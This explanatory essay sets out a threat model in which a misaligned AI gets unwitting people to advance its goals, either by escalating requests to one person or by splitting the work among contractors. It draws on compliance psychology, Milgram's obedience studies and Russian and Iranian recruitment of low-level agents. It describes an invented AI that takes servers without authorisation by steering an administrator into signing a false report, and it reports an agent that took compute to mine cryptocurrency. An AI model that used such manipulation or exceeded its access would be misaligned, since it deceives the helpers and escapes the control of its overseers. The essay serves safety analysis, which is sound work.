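# How a misaligned AI could use unwitting helpers: escalating requests to one person or splitting the work among many

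## Two ways to get help from people who do not know what they are helping

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It might need people to act for it to achieve some of those goals, and people who understood the goal would often refuse to help, or would report it. The AI could still get their help if they did not know what they were helping. Intelligence services, fraudsters and ordinary large organisations have long got work done this way, so most of the evidence comes from cases in which people gave the instructions. Research on AI systems giving them is sparse and recent.

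There are two main ways to get unwitting help. *Escalation* means asking the same person for steadily larger or more harmful acts. *Compartmentalization* means dividing a project among many people so that none of them can see its purpose from their own part. In both cases, the *helper* is the person whose action advances the project, and the *requester* is the person, organisation or AI system that sets the helper's task. In espionage, the requester is usually a *handler*, an intelligence officer or intermediary who directs a recruit.

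The problem can arise without anyone intending harm. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) to "make me lots of money". The agent builds an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to set up the company and organise its meetings. The user, who did not want a pyramid scheme, finds out once it is running.

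### Why a capable AI would still need people

Even a very capable AI may need help from a courier or an office administrator, because capability doesn't give it permission to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, separates four parts of any working agent: the model; the software around it that holds its tools, credentials and limits; the environment it acts on; and the user or institution that gives it authority. A better model improves only the first part, so an AI that reasons very well may still have no login for the machine it needs.

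An AI's most obvious limitation is its lack of physical presence. Software on a server cannot carry a parcel or look behind a door, but a hired person can. Krook adds that the AI also gains the use of that person's senses, such as when a courier checks whether food smells bad before delivering it. Robots may eventually close this gap. The evidence Zhu and Cai reviewed, up to August 2026, shows robots and automated laboratories working in bounded settings, but does not yet show them working reliably unattended in the open world.

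An AI system's lack of legal identity differs from its other gaps because engineering cannot close it. The law currently treats an AI system as software or property, with no legal personality. It cannot open a bank account or register a company in its own name, so someone else's name has to go on the form. The same is true of signatures, because a signature has value when a person will answer for it. Zhu and Cai's list of things that agents ask of people includes accepting responsibility for a judgement the system cannot make.

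People can also provide authorised access, such as opening a server room with their badge or approving a change that only listed engineers may approve. A more capable AI probably needs this help less, since it might break in. Still, an administrator who grants access is doing an ordinary part of the job, and the AI doesn't have to break into anything.

Agents already routinely ask people for missing information and credentials, for approval of irreversible actions, and for help with physical objects, so a request for a favour is not in itself a warning sign. An agent can also hire strangers through a *gig platform*, a website or app for arranging single short tasks. Some of these platforms are open to AI agents. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, for example, offers to send someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package. Zhu and Cai conclude that an agent can buy physical presence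 or identity-dependent access this way, and so get past the technical limits on its software.

An AI could get help by saying what the work is for and paying for it, and for most purposes that would be simpler than deceiving people. Hiding the purpose is useful only when an honest request would fail.

### An example: the idle servers

In an invented example, a company uses an AI system to schedule jobs on its servers, which are half idle at night. The AI has developed its own goal, which needs more computing power than it is allowed, so it sets out to gain control of the spare machines without authorisation. Nobody is hurt, and what the AI would do with the capacity does not matter here.

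Krook cites a real case of an AI pursuing a similar goal. An AI agent at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, took computing resources during its training to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for this and the task did not need it. By Krook's account, the agent acted on its own. In the invented company, an AI could not do so because only a person can release the machines.

One way is escalation, in which the AI makes a series of requests to a single administrator, each not much bigger than the last. It first asks her to let an overnight job run an hour past its limit. The job is real and the machines are idle, so she agrees. A week later it asks her to make the extension permanent, which will save them both a message. Next it asks her to reserve a block of machines for maintenance, but is vague about what the maintenance involves. Then it asks her to approve a request that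 ought to go to her manager. By the end of the quarter she is signing a capacity report that lists the reserved machines as out of service, though she knows they are running.

In the other version, the AI hires a dozen contractors for seemingly unrelated errands instead of approaching the administrator. One contractor registers a business name, another collects post from a rented mailbox, a third proofreads a letter, a fourth draws a logo, and a fifth copies a list of details into a customer form. Together, the errands create a customer that exists only on paper, and the company's booking system accepts it as the holder of the idle machines. Each errand is a *fragment*, one helper's part of a compartmentalized project.

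Intelligence agencies have a similar term for this practice, "compartmentation". The definition in the US Intelligence Community Staff's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* (1989) includes running an intelligence organisation so that one component learns about another only what its assigned duties require. Officers in such an organisation know whom they work for and that colleagues are keeping things from them, but the contractors do not know that their errands are part of anything larger.

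An AI might also divide the work without intending to deceive anyone. AI agents commonly plan by breaking a goal into sub-tasks, and Krook points out that people who receive only a sub-task may not know that it is part of a crime. His example is a violent plot split into five errands, each of them legal. An AI that planned in the usual way and hired a different stranger for each step would hide its purpose from all of them, whether or not it meant to.

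The two versions also differ in what it takes to stop them. *Exposure* happens when someone able to stop the project learns of it. The administrator could expose the project by herself, in one conversation with her manager. In the contractors' case, someone would probably have to do some *linking* first, which means connecting separate fragments to one another or to a common requester.

### How much the helpers know

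"Not knowing" covers several states of mind, which affect what a helper will do next and how much blame they deserve. A workable scale has four levels.

| Level | The helper's state of mind | The administrator | A contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Does not know, and does not suspect, that the act serves a harmful project | Extends an overnight job by an hour | Proofreads a letter and collects the fee |
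| Suspicious | Has noticed something that does not fit, and has not settled what it means | Wonders why maintenance takes so many machines | Wonders why a firm with no website needs a mailbox |
| Wilfully blind | Suspects the harmful purpose and deliberately avoids finding out | Stops looking at what the reserved machines are running | Decides not to look the firm up, in case the work dries up |
| Knowing | Understands the harmful purpose and acts anyway | Signs the false capacity report | Would have to learn of the whole project from some other source |

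The hardest distinction to draw from outside is between suspicion and wilful blindness. A suspicious helper might still ask a question, and might stop if the answer were bad, whereas a wilfully blind one does not ask, because a bad answer would oblige them to stop. Krook describes hired workers with a "don't ask questions" approach, and courts have their own tests for such people. People higher up the chain do this too. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999), a psychologist's review of how ordinary people come to take part in cruelty, describes officials who avoid asking obvious questions because they would rather not know the answers. One of Bandura's examples is the US secretary of state who told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know," during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

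A similar scale is already in official use for money mules, people who move funds on someone else's behalf and often launder the proceeds of crime by doing so. *Money Mules*, a public warning from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), sorts them into three groups. Unwitting mules are unaware of any wider scheme. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind, and some go on opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. Complicit mules know their role and may recruit others. IC3 adds that witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, but it gives no figures, so the claim rests on the agency's experience alone. If this is right, a helper can go from unwitting to witting after recruitment while doing much the same work.

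### Changed judgement and missing information

The administrator sees everything she does, including which machines she reserves and what she writes in the report. Escalation changes how she judges these acts. By the twelfth week, something she would have refused outright in the first looks like a small addition to what she already does. Bandura's account of gradual moral disengagement describes this process. People begin with milder acts that they can tolerate with some discomfort, repetition weakens their self-reproach, and they may not notice that they are changing. Bandura was writing about violence, so applying his account to office favours is an analogy, though a natural one.

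Compartmentalization leaves the contractors' judgement unchanged. If asked to help an AI take over a company's machines, the proofreader would presumably refuse, on the last day as on the first. Compartmentalization works by withholding the information that would lead a conscientious person to refuse. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined a marketplace open to AI agents and found that workers see a task description but not the aim behind it, and cannot reliably tell whether a human is hiring them.

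A helper who gets escalating requests tends to stop being unwitting, because the larger requests are themselves evidence that something is wrong. The administrator can infer nothing from a request for an hour's extension, but she can infer a good deal from a request to sign a false report, whoever is asking and whatever reason they give. By the time the requester gets what it most wanted, the helper is usually at least suspicious, and the strategy works only if she carries on anyway. A helper who does one part of a divided task can stay unwitting until the task is finished, and quite possibly for good.

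These are tendencies, and both have exceptions. A false story that grows along with the requests can keep an escalated helper from realizing what they are helping for a long time. IC3 describes mules who believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. When the work is split among many people, some pieces are hard to make look innocent. The contractor who fills in the form to claim the servers learns that the project involves servers, and so has more to go on than the one who drew the logo. It is an open question how far a serious project can be divided before some piece reveals its purpose, and there is reason to doubt that many projects divide as neatly as an invented one.

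Dividing work can also affect people who know what it is for. Bandura argues that when an enterprise splits its work into jobs that each seem harmless, people concentrate on doing their own job efficiently and stop thinking about whether it is right. He cites a prison guard who took part in 126 executions by gas and whose whole task was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," the guard said. He said the work troubled him at home at first but eventually became just another job. The narrowness and repetition of his task affected his judgement without hiding its purpose from him. His case therefore belongs with the administrator's, even though his employer had divided the labour.

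A requester could combine the two strategies, for instance by giving a reliable contractor a second, larger errand. The requester then doesn't have to find someone new, but the contractor has two pieces of the work to compare.

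## How growing requests change what one person will do

Most experiments on growing requests use favours that harm nobody, such as answering a survey or giving to charity, and test whether people who agree to a small request are then more likely to agree to a larger one. Only a few involve cheating, bribery or electric shocks. These are closer to what a misaligned AI might need from a helper, but their results are much harder to reconcile.

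### The foot-in-the-door effect

Psychologists call the basic technique *foot-in-the-door*. The requester asks for a small favour first and the larger one it wants later. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) gave the technique its name and tested it in two experiments in Palo Alto, California.

In the first experiment, a man calling on behalf of a consumers' group asked women to let five or six men spend two hours in their homes, counting and classifying the household products. Three days earlier, he had asked some of these women a few questions about soap. A second group had agreed to answer his questions, but he never asked them. A third had only listened to him describe his organisation, and a control group had not heard from him before.

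In the second experiment, a visitor asked residents to put up a huge, badly lettered road-safety sign in their front yards. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of them either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition. The small sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

| Large request | Earlier contact | Agreed to the large request |
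|---|---|---|
| Home visit | None | 22% |
| Home visit | Heard about the organisation | 28% |
| Home visit | Agreed to a survey that never took place | 33% |
| Home visit | Request for a short survey, which followed at once | 53% |
| Yard sign | None | 17% |
| Yard sign | Request to display a small safe-driving sign | 76% |
| Yard sign | Any of the other three small requests | 47–48% |

Simply knowing about the caller made little difference to whether people agreed in the first experiment. A personal bond is also unlikely to explain the second experiment's results, because the person who asked about the yard sign behaved as if he had nothing to do with the earlier visitor (Dolinski, 2016, *Techniques of Social Influence*).

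The percentages include people who turned down the small request. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the original paper, notes that only about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap survey, and that none of the others later accepted the home visit. Roughly four in five of the women who answered the questions therefore accepted the visit. Those women were probably more obliging to begin with, so that figure exaggerates the survey's effect. The 53% is the fairer measure of the technique because it also counts the women who refused the survey, and it is still higher than the acceptance rate among women who were asked only once.

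Later researchers found a much weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments available by then and found a correlation of .17 between getting a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58% agree when the small request comes first and 42% agree when it doesn't. The correlation for the best condition in the yard-sign experiment is about .59. Dillard and colleagues also found that the technique works only when the topic is helping other people or a good cause, and that the time between the two requests made no difference.

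*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) describes repeats of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. The paper also reports that compliance fell over the decade. Macmillan Learning questions whether any woman today would let five or six strange men into her home because of a phone call. If nearly everyone refuses that request, whether or not a smaller one came first, the experiment is unlikely to show an effect, so these failures may reflect the particular request more than the technique. They are still a reason not to expect people now to respond as they did in 1966.

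### Why one agreement leads to another

Freedman and Fraser thought that people who grant a small favour without any pressure start to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". The psychologist Daryl Bem developed the idea into *self-perception theory*, which holds that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A resident who has signed a road-safety petition, and can think of no outside reason for doing so, concludes that she cares about road safety, so refusing the yard sign would be out of character.

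This is still the best-known explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Dolinski describes experiments by Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) that measured self-image and compliance in the same people. Participants spent five to ten minutes helping to prepare a study, rated their own altruism, and then were asked to take part in a long experiment. On average, helping raised both their altruism ratings and their rate of agreement, but in different people. Those who came to see themselves as altruists were no more likely to agree than the control group.

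Dolinski also objects that people hear dozens of requests in two weeks and refuse some of them, so it would be odd if a single petition settled how they saw themselves. He suggests that people grant small favours automatically and stop to think only when they get a larger request, which reminds them that they agreed to something similar. On this account, an earlier favour helps the requester only if the person recalls it when the larger request comes.

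Some people may agree to a larger request because they want to be consistent. In an experiment by Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995), which Dolinski reports, participants first filled in a scale measuring how much they valued consistency. The researchers later asked them to complete a 50-item questionnaire, in some cases after three quick questions about television. Among people who scored high on the scale, the quick questions raised agreement from 50% to 66%. The questions made no real difference among low scorers, of whom 71% agreed without them and 68% with them.

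Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several processes operate at once, including self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, the attributions people make about why they and others act, and *reactance*, the urge to resist perceived pressure. Some of these work against the requester, which is how Burger explains studies in which the technique failed or lowered compliance.

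Starting with a small request can backfire if the same person makes a larger one immediately afterward. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) found that people were then less likely to agree than if there had been no first request. They may have felt pushed, or felt that they had already done their share. Either waiting two days or having someone else make the second request raised agreement above the control group's level.

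### Agreeing before the full cost is clear

In the *low-ball procedure*, the requester gets agreement to something and then makes it more burdensome. For example, a car salesman agrees a price with a customer, then claims to have discovered that the car will cost $500 more. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 published studies. Across them, 54% of people agreed to the more burdensome request when the requester had started with an easier one, compared with 33% of people who heard the more burdensome request from the start. Journals tend to favour positive results, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller. The procedure also works when the requester removes a benefit after the person has agreed, but only if the person initially felt free to refuse.

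Burger and Caputo consider three explanations and think all of them probably contribute. People may feel committed to the act, committed to the person who asked, or worried about looking insincere if they back out. In experiments by Burger and Petty (1981), the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the more demanding terms, which supports the second explanation. Burger and Cornelius (2003) found that the effect also weakened when the requester interrupted people before they could say yes aloud.

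The size of the increase seems to matter a great deal. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to give $2 to a cancer charity. When the requester asked for the whole sum at once, 26% gave it. When the requester asked for $1.50 and then another 50 cents, 41% gave the full $2. That fell to 19% when the first request was for $1, and to 11% when it was for 50 cents. Burger and Caputo found the same pattern across the other studies that allowed a comparison. In all four published studies where starting low and then raising the request failed to increase compliance, the final request was at least 1.5 times the first.

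A requester who has to keep each increase small will need many of them. Going from $1.50 to $2 is an increase of a third, and at that rate a request takes eight increases to grow tenfold. The low-ball studies tested a single increase, so they do not show whether people would accept eight in a row. Harm is also hard to measure on a scale like dollars, and some requests differ in kind from the one before.

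People can also become more committed without anyone asking them for more. In an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw (1976), business students decided how to invest a company's money. After bad results, students who had chosen the failing investment themselves put more into it than students who had taken over someone else's choice.

### When the next step is wrong

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether small wrongs lead to bigger ones, building on Bandura's account of moral disengagement. In one experiment, participants worked through rounds of problems for money and could cheat. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Big Think, 50% of the group whose reward rose gradually cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last, for $2.50 a problem. In a second group, who had no chance to cheat until the last round,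 only about 30% did so for the same $2.50.

Most of that difference was present in the first round. More people cheated for 25 cents at the start than the second group did for $2.50 at the end, and the tenfold rise in pay added only another ten percentage points. The small stakes seem to have drawn people in, and most of them kept cheating, which supports the idea that people easily commit a trivial first wrong and then tend not to stop.

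In four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had already taken part in minor corruption. The first experiment was a five-round auction game, as Pacific Standard reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, so a bigger prize for the sudden act cannot explain the result. Köbis suggests, in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, especially in quick succession.

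The two sets of experiments may conflict partly because they escalated different things. For Welsh's participants, the reward rose while the kind of cheating stayed much the same, whereas in Köbis's experiments the corruption itself became more serious. Köbis's experiments are closer to the case of an AI that escalates its requests, because the AI needs the helper's acts to get worse. However, neither set tests requests directly, since the participants were taking opportunities for their own gain and nobody was asking them for a favour.

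Broader research has tested whether a first bad act makes a second more likely. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports two meta-analyses of experiments in which people did, recalled or imagined something good or bad and then faced another moral choice. The analysis of bad first acts covered 132 effects and more than 14,000 participants. It found no reliable tendency, under any conditions, for a bad act to lead to more bad behaviour. Instead, people tended to make up for the bad act by doing something good afterwards, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

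The analysis of good first acts covered 217 effects and more than 31,000 participants. A good act reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the effect was somewhat larger, at 0.44 of a standard deviation. In studies that gave people a chance to behave badly, a good act made bad behaviour slightly more likely, as if people felt they had earned some leeway. Earlier reanalyses suggest that publication bias has inflated this finding, and several attempts to replicate well-known examples of it have failed.

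These results suggest that escalation works best while the requests still look like help, which is also when the helper is most likely to be unwitting. They give much less support to the common idea that one bad act leads to the next. But the experiments usually measured only one further choice, and a requester who keeps asking might get a different result.

A requester would also benefit if the people around the helper failed to notice a gradual change. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that they do. In its first experiment, 76 participants looked at pictures of jars holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected other people's estimates of the contents. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved. Each approval had a one in ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was badly wrong. For half the participants, the estimates jumped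 from about $10 to about $14 in the eleventh round, while for the other half they rose to the same level by 40 cents a round. The paper reports that people were more willing to accept the inflated estimates when the increase had been gradual.

That finding now deserves little weight. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims and that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page about where the paper's data came from, which also records that he never had access to the raw data. The effect was also absent in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, where professional auditors who assessed executives' decisions did not react to whether the misconduct had developed gradually. There is therefore no good evidence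 that a colleague would be more likely to miss a slow change in the administrator's approvals than a sudden one.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiment with a graded series of harmful acts. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man acted as a teacher and read word pairs to a learner in the next room, who was an accomplice. The teacher had to give the learner an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The shock generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner received no real shocks, but nearly all the teachers believed he did.

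The experimenter had four set replies for a teacher who wanted to stop, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". Twenty-six of the 40 men went all the way to 450 volts. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that about 1% would.

The small steps did not stop the men from noticing how far they had gone. They had to announce the voltage before every shock, and afterwards they rated the last few shocks as extremely painful, an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered as they went on.

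None of the men stopped before 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall. Five refused to continue after that shock. Another four gave the next shock, heard the pounding again and then refused. Nine of the 14 refusals therefore came just after the pounding interrupted the routine.

Steven Gilbert, a psychologist, argued in 1981 that the gradual increase in voltage helps explain why so many people obeyed in Milgram's experiments. Each shock was only slightly worse than the last, so a man who had just given 285 volts had no obvious reason to refuse 300. Dolinski cites Gilbert for the similar point that new totalitarian regimes rarely begin by demanding extremely immoral acts but increase their demands over time.

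Milgram never seems to have tested whether raising the shock in small steps made people more likely to obey. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the 23 conditions he ran. He changed the learner's distance, the experimenter's authority, the building and much else, but none of the descriptions mentions a change to the 15-volt steps. A direct test would compare how many teachers obeyed when they started near the top of the scale and when they started at the bottom. Outside obedience research, Wang, Welsh and Köbis varied how gradual the increase was, but their results conflict.

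One of Milgram's conditions suggests that small steps are not enough on their own. When teachers could choose the shock level, only one of 40 went to 450 volts. They could still have gone up in small steps, but nobody was telling them to. Haslam and colleagues found that the experimenter's directiveness was one of eight factors that independently affected how many people went to the maximum shock. They also warn that archival research has found troubling discrepancies between Milgram's account of his methods and what happened in the laboratory, so the exact percentages need some caution.

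### What payment changes

Many of the helpers an AI might use would be working for money, and payment undermines the self-perception explanation. Someone who does an unpaid favour may conclude that she is a helpful person, but if she is paid, she can conclude that she did it for the money. She then learns nothing about her character, and the favour gives her no reason to help again for free.

In an experiment that Dolinski describes, Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) telephoned people and asked them to spend five minutes discussing pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had given the first interview unpaid, 64% agreed, compared with 45% of a control group who had received no earlier call and 33% of those who had been paid. Dillard and colleagues also found that the success of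 making a small request first depended on whether that request came with an incentive.

Like money, a good reason for the first favour can weaken its effect on later helping. Seymour Uranowitz (1975) had a man ask shoppers to watch his bag while he looked for either a lost dollar bill or his lost wallet. Soon afterwards, a second person walked by and dropped a parcel. Of the shoppers who had watched the bag, 80% told the second person about the parcel if the man had lost a dollar, and 45% did if he had lost his wallet. Of the shoppers who had not watched a bag, 35% did. The lost wallet was such an obvious reason to help that the shoppers did not need to explain the favour by their own kindness.

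In some experiments, people who were paid still went further. Milgram's men received $4.50, though he told them that the money was for coming to the laboratory and was theirs to keep whatever happened. Welsh's participants cheated because it earned them money. Zuckerman's experiment tested whether people paid for one favour would then do another for free. A contractor paid for every task faces a different choice, because the fee is a reason to accept each new request.

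A paid helper could keep going out of habit. Dolinski thinks people grant easy, frequent requests without asking themselves why, and a contractor who has completed ten small jobs for a client may accept the eleventh in the same way. Writers on corruption in organisations have argued that people come to see a practice as acceptable once it is routine. Gino and Bazerman, who review that work, point out that it offers no empirical evidence for this, though the idea is plausible and the prison guard in Bandura's example described something like it.

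Rising pay could also lead a helper to accept larger requests. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists self-serving rewards and gradual change among the factors that earlier studies have linked to moral disengagement. A helper who comes to rely on the income also has more to lose by refusing. But a sudden rise in the fee can make the helper suspicious about why such a simple errand pays so much.

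Fear is perhaps the most powerful of these, and the one we learn least about from laboratory experiments. Once a helper has done something wrong, stopping does not undo it, and reporting the requester means admitting her own part, so the requester may not need to threaten her. In most laboratory studies, participants have little to fear from the experimenter, which may be one reason Ferguson and colleagues found that a first bad act did not reliably lead to another. The paid recruits of intelligence services provide better evidence of the effects of fear.

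### How this applies to the administrator

In the example of the idle servers, the AI's first two requests, for an hour's extension and then for a permanent one, come close to the conditions in which escalation works. The second request resembles the first, and similar requests won the most agreement in the yard-sign experiment. The week between them is also long enough to avoid the backfire that Chartrand and colleagues found. Self-perception probably plays little part, because approving such requests is the administrator's job and she doesn't need to explain her agreement as generosity. She would more likely agree out of habit or a wish to be consistent.

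The request to reserve machines for maintenance is closer to the low-ball procedure, because she agrees to something vague and learns its full size later. If the block is slightly bigger than she expected, the evidence suggests she may well accept it. But if it is twice as big, her earlier agreement may not help the AI at all, and the difference could make her suspicious.

From the fourth request on, the experiments are a much weaker guide. Approving something that should have gone to her manager breaks a rule, and signing the false capacity report at the end of the quarter is a lie in her own name. The foot-in-the-door studies mostly concern good causes, and the studies of wrongdoing have mixed results on whether earlier wrongs make a serious one more likely. The report is also a different kind of request from an extra hour on a server, so it could interrupt her routine as the pounding on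 the wall interrupted Milgram's teachers, nine of whom refused within two shocks of first hearing it.

Those teachers also had an experimenter in the room telling them to continue. When Milgram had the experimenter leave and tell the teacher to carry on alone, only nine of 40 went to the top of the scale, compared with 25 of 40 in the corresponding condition where he stayed. An AI that messages the administrator is probably more like the absent experimenter, unless her employer has told her to treat its instructions as orders.

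Each extra request also gives her another chance to refuse. If she had a 90% chance of agreeing to each of the five requests, the AI would get its signed report about 59% of the time. At 80% per request, that falls to about 33%. Escalation helps the AI only if the earlier favours make her enough more willing to sign to outweigh the risk that she refuses one of them. Freedman and Fraser's callers managed this over two requests, but none of these experiments followed one person through five requests over three months. If Köbis is right about sudden opportunities, the AI might do better to ask her for the false report without any build-up.

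## Recruits whose tasks grew: the Russian and Iranian cases

Russia and Iran have both recruited strangers online, paid them for small jobs and then asked some of them to commit arson or murder. These cases are the best field evidence on escalation. Most recruits had never met the person giving them instructions, and many did not know at first who was paying them. They risked prison for the money, and some kept doing so for several years.

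### Russia's low-level agents

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research foundation, and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, keep a dataset of sabotage, arson and similar operations in Europe that they attribute to Russia. The latest update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was their most important motive.

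Recruiters often raised the pay as the tasks became more serious, a pattern that ICCT calls "dual-escalation". They started by offering very small sums for fairly simple tasks, and in some cases the recruit eventually took part in a major arson or bombing. The update does not report how many of the 172 followed this path.

In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) analysed 145 people who had carried out or supported Russian operations in Europe and found that more than a third took part in several operations. He describes them as "quite frequently reused" in the abstract of *Russia's low-level agents*, but most have no known second operation. A second operation also need not be more serious than the first, so escalation from one operation to the next may be common, but it is not the rule. Counting operations would also miss cases where a recruit's tasks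 grew within a single operation, for example from photographing a building to setting fire to it.

The two datasets cover the same campaign and probably many of the same people, so neither independently confirms the other. Schuurman also found that the networks were compartmentalised, with handlers and intermediaries between intelligence officers and recruits. Russia has therefore been escalating its requests to individual recruits while also splitting the work among many people.

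Analysts disagree about whether handlers intend to move recruits on to harder tasks. Hans-Jakob Schindler, a terrorism expert quoted in the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), says that handlers hire them for a single purpose. *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, argues that Soviet services gave untrained recruits harder assignments as they proved themselves, and that Russian services still hope to do so. Its modern example is Dylan Earl, whose group burned down a London warehouse holding equipment for Ukraine. But according to ICCT, Earl approached Russian intelligence himself and shared its aims, so his case is weak evidence of how escalation affects someone who would otherwise have refused.

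Some recruiters skip the small tasks. In OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), an investigation by several European newsrooms, journalists posed as a fictional Estonian land surveyor who wanted extra money and answered an advertisement on the messaging app Telegram. In their first conversation, the recruiter proposed burning military vehicles and killing people, for about $10,000 per job. Officials from four security agencies said the exchange closely resembled real cases. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, calls this kind of recruitment "trash fishing" because few people respond but asking costs almost nothing. A requester who can ask thousands of people has less need to persuade any one of them gradually.

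The experiments on growing requests mostly tested one person at a time, but roughly 90% of the perpetrators ICCT studied acted with at least one other person. Friends did some of the recruiting, especially of young people. The recruiter in OCCRP's investigation was disappointed to hear that the surveyor was working alone, because a group could do more.

These recruits often did not know who the client was. A person who sets fire to a stranger's car knows that it does harm, whoever is paying. A source in a German security agency told OCCRP that low-level agents often cannot tell whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service. In one of ICCT's cases, handlers offered a reward in a white-supremacist Telegram group for attacking a house, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Anyone who accepted would have known that the attack was harmful but been mistaken about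 who was behind it. Recruits like these are not unwitting, unlike couriers who do not know what they are carrying. But their ignorance of the client may be enough for a requester who mainly needs to stay hidden.

### One Israeli recruit's 25 days

There is more detailed evidence of what Iran's Israeli recruits knew, because some of their cases have reached court. One of the fullest accounts is *State of Israel v. Stern* (2026), the Jerusalem District Court's sentencing judgment for Elimelech Stern, a religious student and scribe in his early twenties. He was married with two small children and was short of money. He bought a smartphone, which his ultra-Orthodox community forbids, and joined a Telegram group hoping to earn money quickly.

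On 2 June 2024 Stern began exchanging messages with an account in the name of "Anna Elena", which prosecutors said Iranian intelligence ran. She paid him in cryptocurrency for tasks that included hanging posters in Tel Aviv and hiding cash for someone else to find, and he paid two other Israelis to do some of the work. She also wanted him to deliver packages meant to frighten the recipients, according to Ynet's *Beit Shemesh yeshiva student who spied for Iran sentenced to three years*. One was supposed to contain a sheep's head. When Stern could not find one, she told him to buy a whole sheep, and later settled for a doll, flowers and a knife. He asked whether the knife really had to go in and said he could be imprisoned for it, but she told him to include it.

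She offered $500 for each car window he broke during a demonstration and $3,000 for each vehicle he set alight. Investigators said he agreed to everything except murder and arson. Ynet does not date each request, so it is unclear how steadily they grew, but the requests, which ranged from posters to murder, all came in less than four weeks. Police arrested him on 27 June.

Stern admitted what he had done but denied knowing that he was working for a foreign state. He told the probation service that he had pushed his doubts aside and had taken Anna for a member of a group of extreme anarchists. The judge found that he had at least suspected she was a foreign agent. "He preferred to turn a blind eye," she wrote (translation in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He neither broke off contact nor made the enquiries that could have settled the question, which is wilful blindness. Even by his own account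 Stern was no longer unwitting, because he believed he was helping extremists and knew that the packages were threats. The court convicted him of contact with a foreign agent and conspiracy to threaten, and in February 2026 it sentenced him to three years in prison.

He never committed any violence. His lawyer said this was because he withdrew when he realised the tasks were dangerous. The prosecution said he gave up the violent tasks only because he could not manage them, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the court agreed. If the court was right, he was willing but not very capable, and his refusals are weaker evidence than they seem of which tasks a recruit would refuse on moral grounds.

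An officer of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, testified in the case under the name "Amir" that Iranian handlers use some tasks to build trust or to test whether a recruit is reliable. The foot-in-the-door experiments examined a different reason for starting small, which is that a small first job might make someone more willing to do a bigger one. A small job also shows the handler who follows instructions, and the handler can then take the serious requests only to those people. The recruit's tasks would grow in either case, so an indictment cannot show which process was at work.

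### How far Iran's recruits went

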